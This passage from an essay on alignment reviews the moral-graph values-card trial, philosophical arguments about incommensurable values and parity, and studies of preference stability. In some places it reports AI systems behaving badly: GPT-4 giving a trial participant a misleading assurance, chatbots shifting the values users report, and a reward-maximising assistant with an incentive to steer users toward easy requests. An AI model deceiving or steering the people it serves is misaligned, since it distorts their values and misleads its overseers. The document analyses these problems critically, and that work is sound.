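- ask for a story about a time when the participant lived by the value
- ask about someone the participant admires, and what that person would attend to

GPT-4 checks that the answers aren't merely instrumental, then turns them into a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of attentional policies. The card "Igniting Curiosity", from the homework question, lists signs of genuine curiosity and opportunities to guide users towards their passions. Participants can ask for changes until they are satisfied.

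However, participants don't always see the card from their own interview. The program first searches the existing cards for one with nearly the same policies, and if it finds a match, it shows that card instead. The trial ended with 85 distinct cards, and 97% of the 500 participants reached one, so roughly four in five must have ended up with a card that came from someone else's interview.

### Which of two values is wiser

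To decide which of the values on the cards should guide an answer, Klingefjord and colleagues ask which are wiser. They reject a simple vote because it would ignore the different situations people live in and what some of them have learned from experience. They define one value as wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second there. The first may clarify what mattered about the second, or balance it against other concerns, an idea they take from the philosopher Ruth Chang.

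GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one value to another. In one story, a parent who used to instil discipline realises that the real aim was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a better way to reach it. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser, or answers "not sure". If most say the parent became wiser, the program draws an arrow from discipline to curiosity for that context. Participants did not think a parent would become wiser by moving between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, since the parent would only be attending to something else. The cards and arrows form the *moral graph*.

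To find the leading values, the researchers use PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. A card scores highly if arrows lead to it from cards that themselves score highly. In its standard form,

score of a card = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σ (score of a card with an arrow to it / number of arrows leaving that card)

Suppose participants judge card A wiser than both B and C, and card D wiser than A.

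| Card | Arrows leading to it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0.15 |
| C | 0 | 0.15 |
| A | 2 | 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.405 |
| D | 1 | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.405 = 0.494 |

A has more arrows, but D comes first because it inherits A's standing. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this ranking method to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the referrals. The method assumes that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, then D is wiser than B. They think the trial supports this assumption for a single step and say that longer chains need more research.

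The ranking also depends on which stories GPT-4 writes, because people can vote on a pair of cards only if it has a story. D may come first only because no story included anything wiser. There were also few votes per arrow. 500 people voted on three stories each, casting about 1,500 votes, so the graph's 100 arrows received at most 15 each on average. If the public were evenly split on a question, 15 voters would divide 10 to 5 or more unevenly about 30% of the time.

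### What 500 Americans thought of it

The participants were representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation, and typically took 15 minutes. Their answers were very favourable.

| Share of participants | Response |
|---|---|
| 89.1% | Felt well represented by the process |
| 89% | Thought their card had a fair place in the graph |
| 95% | Felt that the card they had after matching represented them well |
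| 75.2% | Gained respect for other participants |
| 70.3% | Learned something about other people's values |

The 89% figure measures whether participants thought their own card's position was fair, not whether they endorsed the whole graph. Each participant saw their card beside two neighbours, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. Elsewhere in the paper, Klingefjord and colleagues cite the same figure as the share of people with a "less wise" card who ranked the winning one above their own. That is a stronger claim, because someone can accept the result of a fair vote and still think the majority was wrong.

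The researchers also examined whether relevant experience affected the rankings. They used a language model to find 60 interviews about the abortion question with participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These interviews produced 20 different cards. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", which came from 22% of the interviews, or about 13 people. As the researchers added votes from more participants, this card rose in the PageRank order, even though nobody had decided in advance who the experts were. In a simple count of votes, it slipped slightly.

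This example is encouraging, but it concerns one card and one question. The other 47 or so people with relevant experience gave 19 other cards, and the paper doesn't report where those ranked. If they fell while "Informed Autonomy" rose, the graph favoured one view among experienced people rather than experience itself. Comparing the positions of all 20 cards with those of other participants' cards would test this.

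### Feeling understood and being understood

For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two studies, each with 300 people, on Pol.is, a website where users submit short statements and vote on one another's. One study repeated an earlier project that collected rules for a chatbot, and the other asked the abortion question. The new method scored higher on every relevant survey question. But its participants also had a long, attentive conversation about themselves, which Pol.is users did not. Such a conversation may make people feel better represented regardless of what is on the card.

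The 95% approval of matched cards is similarly ambiguous. Most of these participants endorsed a card that came from someone else, perhaps either because they share that person's values or because most people will accept a warm and sensible description of themselves. To find out, researchers could ask participants to pick their own card from several plausible ones. A better test would be whether a card predicts what its owner does in a new situation. The published trial includes neither test.

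*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) provides evidence that people can feel understood by an AI without being well understood. Twenty people chatted with an AI companion for a month and then examined its account of their values. By the end, 13 were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yet its account matched their answers to Schwartz's questionnaire only moderately, overestimating self-direction and underestimating tradition. Participants also objected when the AI read too much into passing remarks or missed cultural nuance. The sample is small, and this chatbot inferred values from casual talk instead of asking about them.

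An interviewer can also change the values it is trying to record. Klingefjord and colleagues published one complete interview, about the abortion question. The participant began by writing that an abortion would be murder. She later recalled that as a student she had thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She said she now considers how others would feel and consults the Bible. The interviewer, GPT-4, offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She accepted it only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own.

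GPT-4 replied that the card would not guide conversations with all users, and asked whether she was satisfied with it. She said no. It then asked whether she was satisfied with the card for her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The interview ended there, with no change to the card. GPT-4's assurance was also misleading, because the institute wanted to use the graph to train one model for everybody. She had talked about other people's feelings, but the card leaves them out. It also mentions feelings of "loyalty and blessing" that she never brought up. We can't tell from one interview how often this happened, but the researchers chose it as their example.

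Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, found that a much less insistent chatbot can influence the values people report. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to advocate values or recommend a decision. The others read a fixed text that the same models had helped write. Those who had talked to a chatbot then gave more weight to personal values, chiefly achievement and power, relative to social ones. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot, and had almost disappeared by the next task.

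Although the effect faded, it is still a concern for an interview method, because participants approve their cards during the conversation, when any influence should be strongest. Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict how much their values shifted, so a satisfaction survey would probably miss the effect. GPT-4 also had more opportunity to influence people in the moral graph trial, because it repeatedly told participants what they seemed to value.

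The stories could also influence voters, because the researchers designed them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. A simple check would be to give another group an equally persuasive story in which a parent moves from curiosity to discipline. If most of them also saw a gain in wisdom, the arrows would reflect how persuasively GPT-4 tells stories.

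### The trials that were to follow

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, which first reported the trial in 2023, warned that participants had judged only the process. None had used a model trained on the graph, and satisfaction would probably fall once the graph had consequences that some people disliked. The institute planned a worldwide trial with 100 questions instead of three, and then a trained model for people to try.

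In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord promised an openly available model, a dataset and a paper within four to six months, with paid evaluators to judge the model. The project's final report contains no results and says only that the money came from other sources. The 2024 paper mentions a larger graph and a model in progress. None of the post titles that the Meaning Alignment Institute had listed by early 2026 announces a second trial or a finished model, and by then its work had moved towards markets and institutions.

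### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents the moral graph as one example of a broader approach. Edelman and colleagues argue that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm people if the operator's goals are bad for them. For example, a social media user wants meaningful connection, but the platform measures this as engagement, the company reports daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Each step loses more of what the user cared about. Edelman and colleagues therefore want to align institutions as well as AI systems with people's values, and to represent those values in a way that survives these steps.

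They think the two usual ways of representing values, preference rankings and plain text, both fail. Like Sotala, they object that a preference ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. Someone may put career above relationships out of ambition or under pressure from others. They consider plain text, such as an instruction to be helpful, too vague. A student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam might get the answers, a refusal or an explanation of the concepts, and each could count as helpful.

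They propose *thick models of value* instead. The word "thick" comes from philosophers' thick concepts, such as "cruel", which describe and evaluate at once. A thick model must distinguish values from addictions, fads and outside pressure, represent norms and shared goals as well as individual ones, and include enough of the reasons behind a value to apply it in new situations.

Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to build a model of human values. One is to restrict what can count as a value, as Klingefjord and colleagues do by excluding instrumental criteria. Another is to accept only values and norms that come from real practices or moral situations. A third is to check what a value does for people, for instance whether it remains useful from many points of view. The last is to require that a new value improve on an old one, which is the relation the arrows in the moral graph are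 meant to show.

The moral graph meets the first requirement only if the interviewer can distinguish a value from a slogan without adding anything of its own. It does little to meet the second, because each card records what one person attends to and each arrow records individual judgements about two cards. The evidence that it meets the third is weak. Participants chose which of six cards would be wise for their question, and they picked cards written for other questions about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that values carry over to new situations, but the program had selected the six cards for their similarity to the participant's own, and very general cards would produce the same result.

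Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Some of the five uses they propose have been tested much more than others.

| Proposed use | Testing so far |
|---|---|
| Assistants that help people act on their values | The 500-person trial tested the interviews, but not an assistant |
| AI agents that understand social norms | Models of norm learning in games; Edelman and colleagues cite contractualist reasoning only as a framework, but its proponents tried it on language models with the 240 cases described earlier |
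| AI negotiators that make commitments based on values | None reported |
| Intermediaries that pay companies according to how much customers benefit | The institute announced an experiment and sought testers in 2025 |
| AI representatives that help to regulate at the speed of AI | None reported |

No published experiment compares a model trained on values cards with one trained on a list of written principles, although that comparison would test the central claim most directly. Like written principles, values cards are text that a language model has to interpret. They are more detailed than an instruction to be helpful, but a model may still be unable to apply them. Under the "Igniting Curiosity" card, for example, ChatGPT should attend to moments when the user's eyes light up, which it can't see in a typed conversation.

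Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which constrains how people express themselves but not what they express. The cards are less neutral than this comparison suggests. Because they list what to attend to while helping someone, people can easily use them to express the hope that the girl will talk to a wise older person, but can hardly use them to express the conviction that she must not have an abortion. In the institute's first report, Republicans and Democrats agreed on how ChatGPT should respond despite their different views on abortion. That agreement is useful to anyone designing a chatbot, but the card format may have produced some of it by leaving out what the two sides disagree about.

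## The case that values resist formal description

Anyone who uses values cards, taxonomies or weights on other people's welfare assumes that a person's values can be written down in a definite form. Some philosophers and anthropologists doubt this. Most of their objections are to summing up an option's worth in one number. These objections are strong, but other kinds of formal model can often meet them. A few objections imply that no formal model could capture what people value, which is much harder to show.

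### Two careers and a small improvement

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the careers were equally good, any improvement to the legal career should make it the better one. But many people who were torn between the two would still be torn if the legal career paid £500 a year more, which suggests that the careers were not equally good to begin with.

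Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this the *small-improvement argument* and sets it out in steps in *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017). Let A be the legal career, A+ the same career with the extra pay, and B the musical career.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good. If they were, B could take A's place in step 2, and A+ would be better than B.

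No single utility function can represent these judgements. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger than the other. Since neither career is better, both must get the same number, say 50. If the extra pay raises the legal career to 51, it also scores higher than the musical career, which contradicts step 3, and any other choice of numbers leads to the same contradiction.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem avoids the problem by assuming *completeness*, which means that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls a pair of options that breaks this rule a *preferential gap*.

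Raz calls such options incommensurable, but Chang uses *incommensurability* to mean the lack of a common unit of measurement, which doesn't by itself make a choice hard. For example, no unit measures how much a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each add to someone's life, yet the achievement clearly adds more.

### Ignorance, vagueness and sets of rankings

Defenders of the utility function can reply that either one career is better or the two are exactly equal, but nobody knows which. People choosing a career do lack a lot of information, so Chang asks instead whether lemon sorbet or warm apple pie tastes better to them right now, which they can hardly get wrong. Someone may try both and find neither tastier. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but they may still find neither tastier. If the two had been exactly equal, the improved pie would now taste better than the sorbet.

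This example is less decisive than it looks. Pie with cream is easy to compare with plain pie because the two are so alike, while pie and sorbet are hard to compare, so an improvement could be big enough to notice in the first comparison and too small to notice in the second. Explaining the difficulty as ignorance keeps the utility function and its mathematics. But it means giving up the idea that someone who knew everything relevant could still find neither option better, and it implies that some exact salary would make up for a life without music.

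People's choices don't settle whether their preferences have gaps. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, considers someone who picks a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. They may prefer Lisbon, they may find neither better and pick at random, or they may have thought about it until they formed a preference. The juice experiments could not have revealed a gap, because an animal that chose each offer equally often counted as valuing them equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that experiments do show gaps in people's preferences, and cite studies including one by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports that about half of the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference don't allow.

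Another reply is that "better" is vague, like "bald". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter. Similarly, there may be no fact about which career is better, even though each way of making "better" precise would rank them. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, contends that the argument cannot distinguish this kind of vagueness from a real failure of comparison. Chang objects that people can settle a vague case however they like, whereas tossing a coin over a career seems wrong. But tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona seems fine, and that choice has the same structure. How wrong a coin toss seems may depend on how much is at stake, in which case the reaction tells us little about vagueness. Anyone who accepts the vagueness reply must give up a definite answer about how the options compare, and therefore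 the single utility function.

A model can also leave some pairs of options unranked, which makes the ranking a *partial order*. Wang describes a study that simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States. Offering organs over longer distances helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but transport takes longer. The researchers recorded total deaths, transport distance and regional differences in access, among other results. They could reject a policy if another did at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. They left the choice among the remaining policies to policymakers.

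This method makes few assumptions about what matters most, so it often gives no guidance. Wang points out that it can't rank preventing the Holocaust above eating a piece of cake, because only the second option includes cake. It also can't distinguish a gap from equality.

A *set of utility functions* gives more guidance. One option counts as better than another if every function in the set ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. If the functions disagree, the ranking has a gap. Suppose a person cares about security and creativity, and thinks any weight on security from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable, with the remaining weight on creativity.

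| Career | Security | Creativity | Score with 0.4 on security | Score with 0.6 on security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Music | 3 | 8 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Law with a small rise | 8.5 | 3 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Law with a huge rise | 11 | 3 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

The functions disagree about law and music, and a small rise doesn't change that, but a huge one does. This matches the judgements in Raz's example. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that preferences over gambles that meet the standard axioms other than completeness can always be represented by a set of functions in this way, under a mild technical condition on the prizes.

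Sets of utility functions can also rank gambles in ways that are not obvious from the outcomes alone. The philosopher Caspar Hare asked how to choose between gambles on options like these. In one, heads brings law with a small rise and tails brings a slightly improved musical career. In the other, heads brings ordinary music and tails brings ordinary law. Whichever way the coin lands, neither gamble's result is better than the other's. Yet if the improved musical career has a creativity of 8.5, the first gamble averages 5.75 under both weights and the second 5.5. Every function in the set ranks the first gamble higher, and Hare also favours it.

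A set of weights doesn't settle every choice, and it also draws an exact boundary around something that seems inexact. In the example, law becomes better than music when its security score reaches 10.5, but not at 10.4. Somebody has to choose the range of weights that produces this boundary, and people who can't say whether law is better than music are unlikely to know that the range ends at 0.4 rather than 0.38.

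### A fourth way to compare

Chang thinks these replies miss what hard choices have in common. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the student newspaper Cherwell, she says that "better", "worse" and "equal" cover every case for lengths and weights but not for values. She adds a fourth relation, *parity*. Two options are on a par if they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good.

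Chang argues that such options are comparable, using the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo as her example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes her argument, which involves a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. If a small change in one respect can't make two artists incomparable, he is comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo.

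The argument has the same form as the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain of sand never stops a heap from being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap too. Parity may still be real, but the argument is a weak reason to believe in it. A set of utility functions doesn't help to decide whether parity exists, because it represents parity and incomparability in the same way. The difference matters mainly for justification. Chang holds that a person can rationally choose between options that are on a par, but that nothing can justify a choice between incomparable options.

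Some philosophers argue that rational people must have complete preferences, because someone whose preferences have gaps could be exploited. Suppose a clarinettist swaps her career for a legal one that is neither better nor worse, and later swaps that for a slightly less successful career in music. Each swap seemed permissible, but she ends up worse off than she began. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a reply by Elliott Thornley, who points out that she can refuse any offer that is worse than something she has already turned down. She would then accept the legal career and reject the second musical one. This rule protects her, but she has to remember her past options, which someone with a utility function doesn't need to do.

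### Applying the word "cruel"

A different objection starts from thick concepts such as "cruel" and "honest", which both describe and evaluate. Li contrasts them with thin concepts such as "good" and "bad", which evaluate but describe very little. Bernard Williams made thick concepts central to *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985).

Cruelty is hard to define in neutral terms. Defining it as "deliberately causing pain" would make some dental work cruel. Adding "without benefiting the victim" would exclude a father who humiliates his son to toughen him up, if it works. Neither definition covers a woman who says nothing when her friend asks whether anyone will miss him. In papers from 1979 and 1981, John McDowell argued that such lists of exceptions need not end. He thought that a kind person responds to each new case by seeing what matters in it, not by applying a formula, and that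 an outsider who didn't understand the concern behind the word "cruel" could not predict how people would use it next. Williams thought that an observer could learn to follow a community's use of such a word without sharing its values, but only by imagining the community's point of view.

If values are *uncodifiable*, the problem extends far beyond utility functions. Even a taxonomy with a thousand properties would fail to capture them if each property were described in value-neutral terms.

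Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith gave the best-known reply in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Children learn moral words such as "cruel" from a limited number of examples, then mostly agree with other speakers about new cases. If the examples had nothing in common except the word people use for them, nobody could learn from them how to apply it to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that there must be a pattern in the acts' morally neutral features, because two acts that are alike in all of these, including the people's motives and history, can't differ in cruelty.

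McDowell's defenders can answer that the pattern exists but is visible only to people who share the concern. The cruel acts resemble one another in being cruel, and a neutral description of them would look like a random list. This answer makes it hard to explain how a child who doesn't yet share the concern could come to share it. Still, the argument from learning proves only that a pattern exists. The pattern may be long, and people may be unable to state it, just as they recognise a friend's face without being able to say how.

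Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models, by imitating human text, may come to approximate the meaning of many evaluative words. A trained model is a long list of numbers with instructions for combining them. If it applies "cruel" to new cases as competent people do, then a formal description of that ability exists, even though nobody can read it as a rule. Such a description would count against the strongest version of McDowell's claim. It would not help anyone define "cruel" in neutral terms, because the model learned from text full of praise and blame.

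Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a middle course, treating a value as a procedure rather than a feature that a program can observe directly. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, a program would have to infer the other person's goal and check whether the action advanced it. To judge whether a research paper is novel, it would have to compare the paper with what researchers already knew. These procedures can be written in code, but they require much more knowledge of the world than calculating a property such as the ratio of requests to offers in uHelp.

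### Love, respect and use

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argued that people value things in different ways, not just in different amounts. They love their children, respect their colleagues, admire a painting and use a washing machine. Each attitude has its own standards. It makes sense to replace a washing machine with a better one, but a parent who thought of a child that way would not love the child. As with Taylor's strong evaluation, the strength of a desire can't express this difference in kind.

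Chang defends comparing values but agrees that a common unit would distort such attitudes. If one unit measured both children and beach holidays, losing one child might be as bad as losing twenty holidays, and losing a more troublesome child only as bad as losing ten.

Anderson goes further and denies that there is always a truth about which of two goods is worth more. In her view, a comparison needs some practical point. Ranking every work of art by its overall merit would be foolish and boring, and people choosing how to spend a free Sunday afternoon do well to follow their mood. In other cases, the two goods play such different parts in a person's thinking that comparing them makes no sense. Suppose someone can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks they would ask what they owe to each person rather than whether a mother is worth more than a friend.

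Raz reached a related conclusion, that refusing to treat companionship as exchangeable for money is part of being a companion. Many people would be indignant, for example, if someone offered them a large sum to leave their husband or wife for a month. Raz did not conclude that companionship is worth more than any amount of money, because that would mean everyone who chose money was acting against reason, which he denied.

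Chang replies to Anderson that people often have to compare such goods. A museum that can afford to restore only one of two damaged paintings has a practical reason to rank them, however dull a complete ranking would be. Choices that people should leave to their moods are a small part of life. And two goods don't need a common property to be comparable, so a difference in how people value them doesn't prove that they can't be compared. The example of the person with the dying mother supports this last point, because that person still has to decide whether they owe more to her or to their friend.

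Formal models can represent some of the differences Anderson describes, as long as they don't start by adding everything up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in three stages, called *evaluate, commensurate, decide*. First, a separate procedure for each value judges the options. Another procedure then combines these judgements as far as the person is willing to, leaving some options unranked if necessary. The last stage makes the choice. Instead of using weights, the combining stage can give one value absolute priority over another, or treat a value as a limit that no option may cross. The nurse might rule out any job that would leave her father without company and then take the best-paid of the rest.

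Anderson could object that such a limit describes what a loving daughter does but not her love. That seems right, but a model meant to predict or guide the daughter's choices may not need to include her love. Anderson's argument is therefore a good reason to reject a single scale, but a weaker reason to reject formal models of choice.

### Values that belong to practices

Most of the proposals so far start with individuals and combine their values later. Some anthropologists and social philosophers think this is backwards. The nurse can want to run a ward only because there are hospitals with wards, ranks and an accepted idea of a successful career. Her wish would have made no sense a thousand years ago, however her brain worked.

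David Graeber developed this view in *Toward an Anthropological Theory of Value* (2001). He saw value as the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, which they can do only through forms that other people recognise, such as wages, medals, heirlooms and academic titles. A society that pays for office work but not for raising children shows which actions it treats as important, whatever its members say in a survey. Graeber thought the most important political struggles were over what counts as valuable, rather than over who gets the most of it.

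Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at MIT, places values in social practices, such as cooking, schooling or marriage. People in a practice use shared meanings to judge what is worth having or avoiding, and they coordinate their behaviour around those judgements. They usually learn the practice before they can question it. The shared meanings can mislead them, for example by making unpaid care look like a natural expression of love rather than work. Even a perfect record of individuals' preferences would include any such distortion.

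Smart and colleagues took a similar idea from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz for their audit of alignment papers. Geertz's example was a wink, which looks exactly like a twitch of the eyelid. Only someone who knows the local code can tell that the wink is a message. A *thick description* includes the purpose and setting that make the movement a wink. Smart and colleagues call a conception of values thick if it includes this kind of detail, and thin if it treats values as bare abstractions. This sense of "thick" is about context, whereas Williams's is about particular words.

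A natural reply is that practices consist of what individuals do and expect of one another, and that individuals can reject them. Some nurses leave a profession whose idea of success they no longer accept, which would be hard to explain if values belonged only to practices. Formal models can also include practices. Game theorists have long modelled conventions, such as driving on the left, as patterns that each person follows because everyone else does. In Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomies, communities have their own definition of fairness.

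The social account mainly challenges models that treat a person's values as fixed facts about that person alone. It also raises a practical problem that better mathematics won't solve. If people still disagree about what counts as success or care, anyone who builds a definition into widely used software is taking a side.

### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues bring several of these objections together in their critique of what they call the *preferentist* approach to AI alignment. This approach assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that an aligned AI should aim to satisfy them. The audit by Smart and colleagues suggests that the approach is common in research that builds on preference training.

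They share Sotala's objection that a preference doesn't reveal the reasons behind it. Since people construct preferences from reasons and values, a program given only someone's preferences can't reliably predict what they would want in a new case.

Reward functions have a more specific weakness. They normally score each action by the current situation, but whether giving Ann £10 keeps a promise depends on what someone told her last week. A designer can add the promise to the description of the situation, but has to foresee which parts of the past will matter. A utility function over whole histories avoids this problem, but it is so flexible that it can fit any behaviour by giving 1 to exactly what a person did and 0 to everything else, which doesn't help predict what anyone will do.

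Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still recommend formal models, including logics that can express promises and deadlines, rewards with a separate number for each value, and utilities that are ranges instead of single numbers. They object that alignment research has mostly used the one format that hides gaps in people's preferences and the reasons behind them.

They also think that gaps could make AI systems safer. Suppose an assistant can earn 10 points on an easy request and 4 on a hard one. It does its best at whatever it is asked, but if it maximises its total over time, it has an incentive to persuade its user to make easy requests. Giving it a different scoring rule for each kind of request doesn't remove this incentive, because the assistant still adds up the points.

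Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build on Thornley's work to suggest a solution in which the assistant has complete preferences about how to handle any given series of requests, but none between one series and another. It would then have no reason to steer the user. They admit that it is unclear how to build this into large systems.

In place of preferences, they want AI systems to follow standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. Wang doubts that this escapes the original problem. A good assistant should be both honest and kind, and negotiation is unlikely to settle exactly how to weigh one against the other. Even if all the experts agreed on the standards with complete certainty, they might also agree that many weightings are acceptable. Role-based standards would still have an advantage over a single score, because people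 can state in a written standard that a case is hard.

### Machines that recognise hard choices

In 2025 Chang proposed designing AI systems that can identify hard choices and refer them to people. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarises a talk Chang gave that February on two mistakes in current designs.

One mistake is to pursue a value through a measurable substitute. A company that wants the best candidate may train a program to find people whose CVs resemble those of its current staff, and the program may mark down good applicants from groups the company has rarely hired. Chang argues that no substitute that leaves out evaluation can track a value across widely varying circumstances, a claim close to McDowell's view of cruelty. She favours small systems that work with evaluative judgements directly, each built for one kind of normative problem.

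The other mistake is to assume that one option must be better unless the two are equal. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, Chang's team is building tools that add parity as a possible result. If a hiring program rates two candidates as on a par, it alerts the hiring committee. The committee discusses which values matter most in the case, and the committee's answer changes how the program ranks later candidates.

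The weights in the table of careers show one way this could work. Suppose a company cares about productivity and teamwork, and accepts any weight on productivity from 0.4 to 0.6. One candidate scores 8 for productivity and 3 for teamwork, and the other scores 3 and 8. Some of the accepted weights favour the first candidate and others favour the second, so the program flags the choice. If the committee commits to productivity and raises the lower limit to 0.55, the first candidate wins at every accepted weight, by at least 5.75 to 5.25. Some later pairs that the program would have flagged will now have a clear winner.

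Wang independently suggests a similar mechanism, in which a system has several reward models with slightly different weights and treats a choice as hard when the models disagree. Simply checking how unsure the system is would not work, since it may give two options equal probability either because it lacks information or because they are equally good.

Chang thinks that people's answers to hard choices can change what they have reason to do. A person who could be equally happy with Tom, Dick or Harry may *commit* to Harry, which makes him the best partner for them. They may instead *drift* into a life with Harry, choosing him without putting themselves behind the choice, in which case he remains on a par with the others. A machine might perfectly predict the commitment a person would make, but if the person never makes it, the machine's values will differ from theirs.

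This part of the proposal depends on the disputed claim that commitments can create reasons. If committing to Harry only reveals what the person already valued, an accurate prediction would do just as well, and the system would need people's answers only as evidence of their values. Flagging hard choices would still be useful, but a better predictor could gradually replace the committee.

Human review also isn't always possible. Wang notes that a self-driving car may face many hard choices in one journey and can't hand each one to the driver. According to Wang, Chang's earlier work didn't explain why AI should have to recognise hard choices when nobody had expected this of ordinary software. Wang's answer is that AI systems often do more general work with less supervision. Hiring is a more promising use, because a committee has time to meet. Chang's first project was a one-year effort with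 simplified "toy" models. Such models can show that a program can flag hard choices, but not that companies then choose better.

Handing hard choices to a committee could also bring back the bias that the design is meant to prevent. A committee might favour productivity when the more productive candidate is a man and teamwork when the better team player is a man, with a respectable reason for each decision. Applying every commitment to later candidates would offer some protection, because the committee would have to reverse its own weights to keep discriminating, and the program could record each reversal.

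## Whether measurements find stable values

Chang holds that committing to one of two options can change what a person has reason to do. Many psychologists claim more broadly that asking people what they prefer often helps create the preference. The opposing view is that questionnaires and interviews measure priorities people already have. Answers about unfamiliar choices depend heavily on how researchers ask. People's ratings of broad values are much more stable, often lasting a decade or more, but any single answer is noisy and a conversation can shift it.

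### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Suppose a woman can play one of two bets, and also names the lowest price at which she would sell each.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings | Her price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 90% | $10 | $9 | $8 |
| Long shot | 30% | $30 | $9 | $11 |

A person may choose a safe bet over a long shot yet put a higher price on the long shot. No utility function is consistent with both answers. If the safe bet is worth $8 to her and the long shot $11, and she prefers more money to less, she should choose the long shot. If she also traded at her stated prices, she would swap the long shot for the safe bet, sell the safe bet for $8 and buy the long shot back for $11. She would then have the bet she started with and $3 less.

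Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported such *preference reversals* in 1971. Nearly three-quarters of their participants put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern two years later among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that faults in the experiments had caused the effect, but they still found it in their improved version.

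The usual explanation is that people who name a price start from the prize and adjust too little for the odds, but pay more attention to the odds when they choose. Carelessness alone can't explain the reversals, because it would produce the opposite reversal (choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher) about as often, and that was much rarer. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often have no ready-made preference to report and form one when asked, by a method that depends on the question.

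Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review similar findings, such as that people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. They conclude that eliciting a preference is itself an intervention. But they also distinguish between passing wants, goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values, which they describe as relatively persistent. They add that choosing changes people's preferences most often when those preferences were weak or uncertain. Few people have an opinion about a 30% chance of $30 before a researcher asks, but someone who has looked after a parent for years may only have to remember what matters to them. The reversals are therefore strong evidence about preferences between bets, but much weaker evidence about values.

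### The same people twelve years apart

Long-term studies test stability more directly by giving the same people a questionnaire several times. Researchers usually report *rank-order* correlations, which show, for example, whether people who rated security higher than other participants still do so years later. A correlation of 1 means everyone kept their place in the order, and 0 means the earlier order doesn't help predict the later one.

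Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys. Averaged over nine values, scores correlated at 0.53 between neighbouring surveys and 0.44 between the first and the last, twelve years apart. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, found higher correlations for 270 people in their twenties, 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. Young adults' values should change more than those of a general population, so the gap probably reflects differences in the questionnaires or the samples.

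A correlation of 0.53 seems low, but the Dutch figure hardly depends on the interval. It was 0.53 after one year and also after three. If a one-year correlation of 0.53 came entirely from real change, and people changed at that rate every year, the correlation after twelve years would be 0.53¹², which is less than 0.001. A simple model with two components fits much better. Each answer combines a lasting part, which drifts slowly, with a temporary part that is new each time:

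correlation after t years = L × sᵗ

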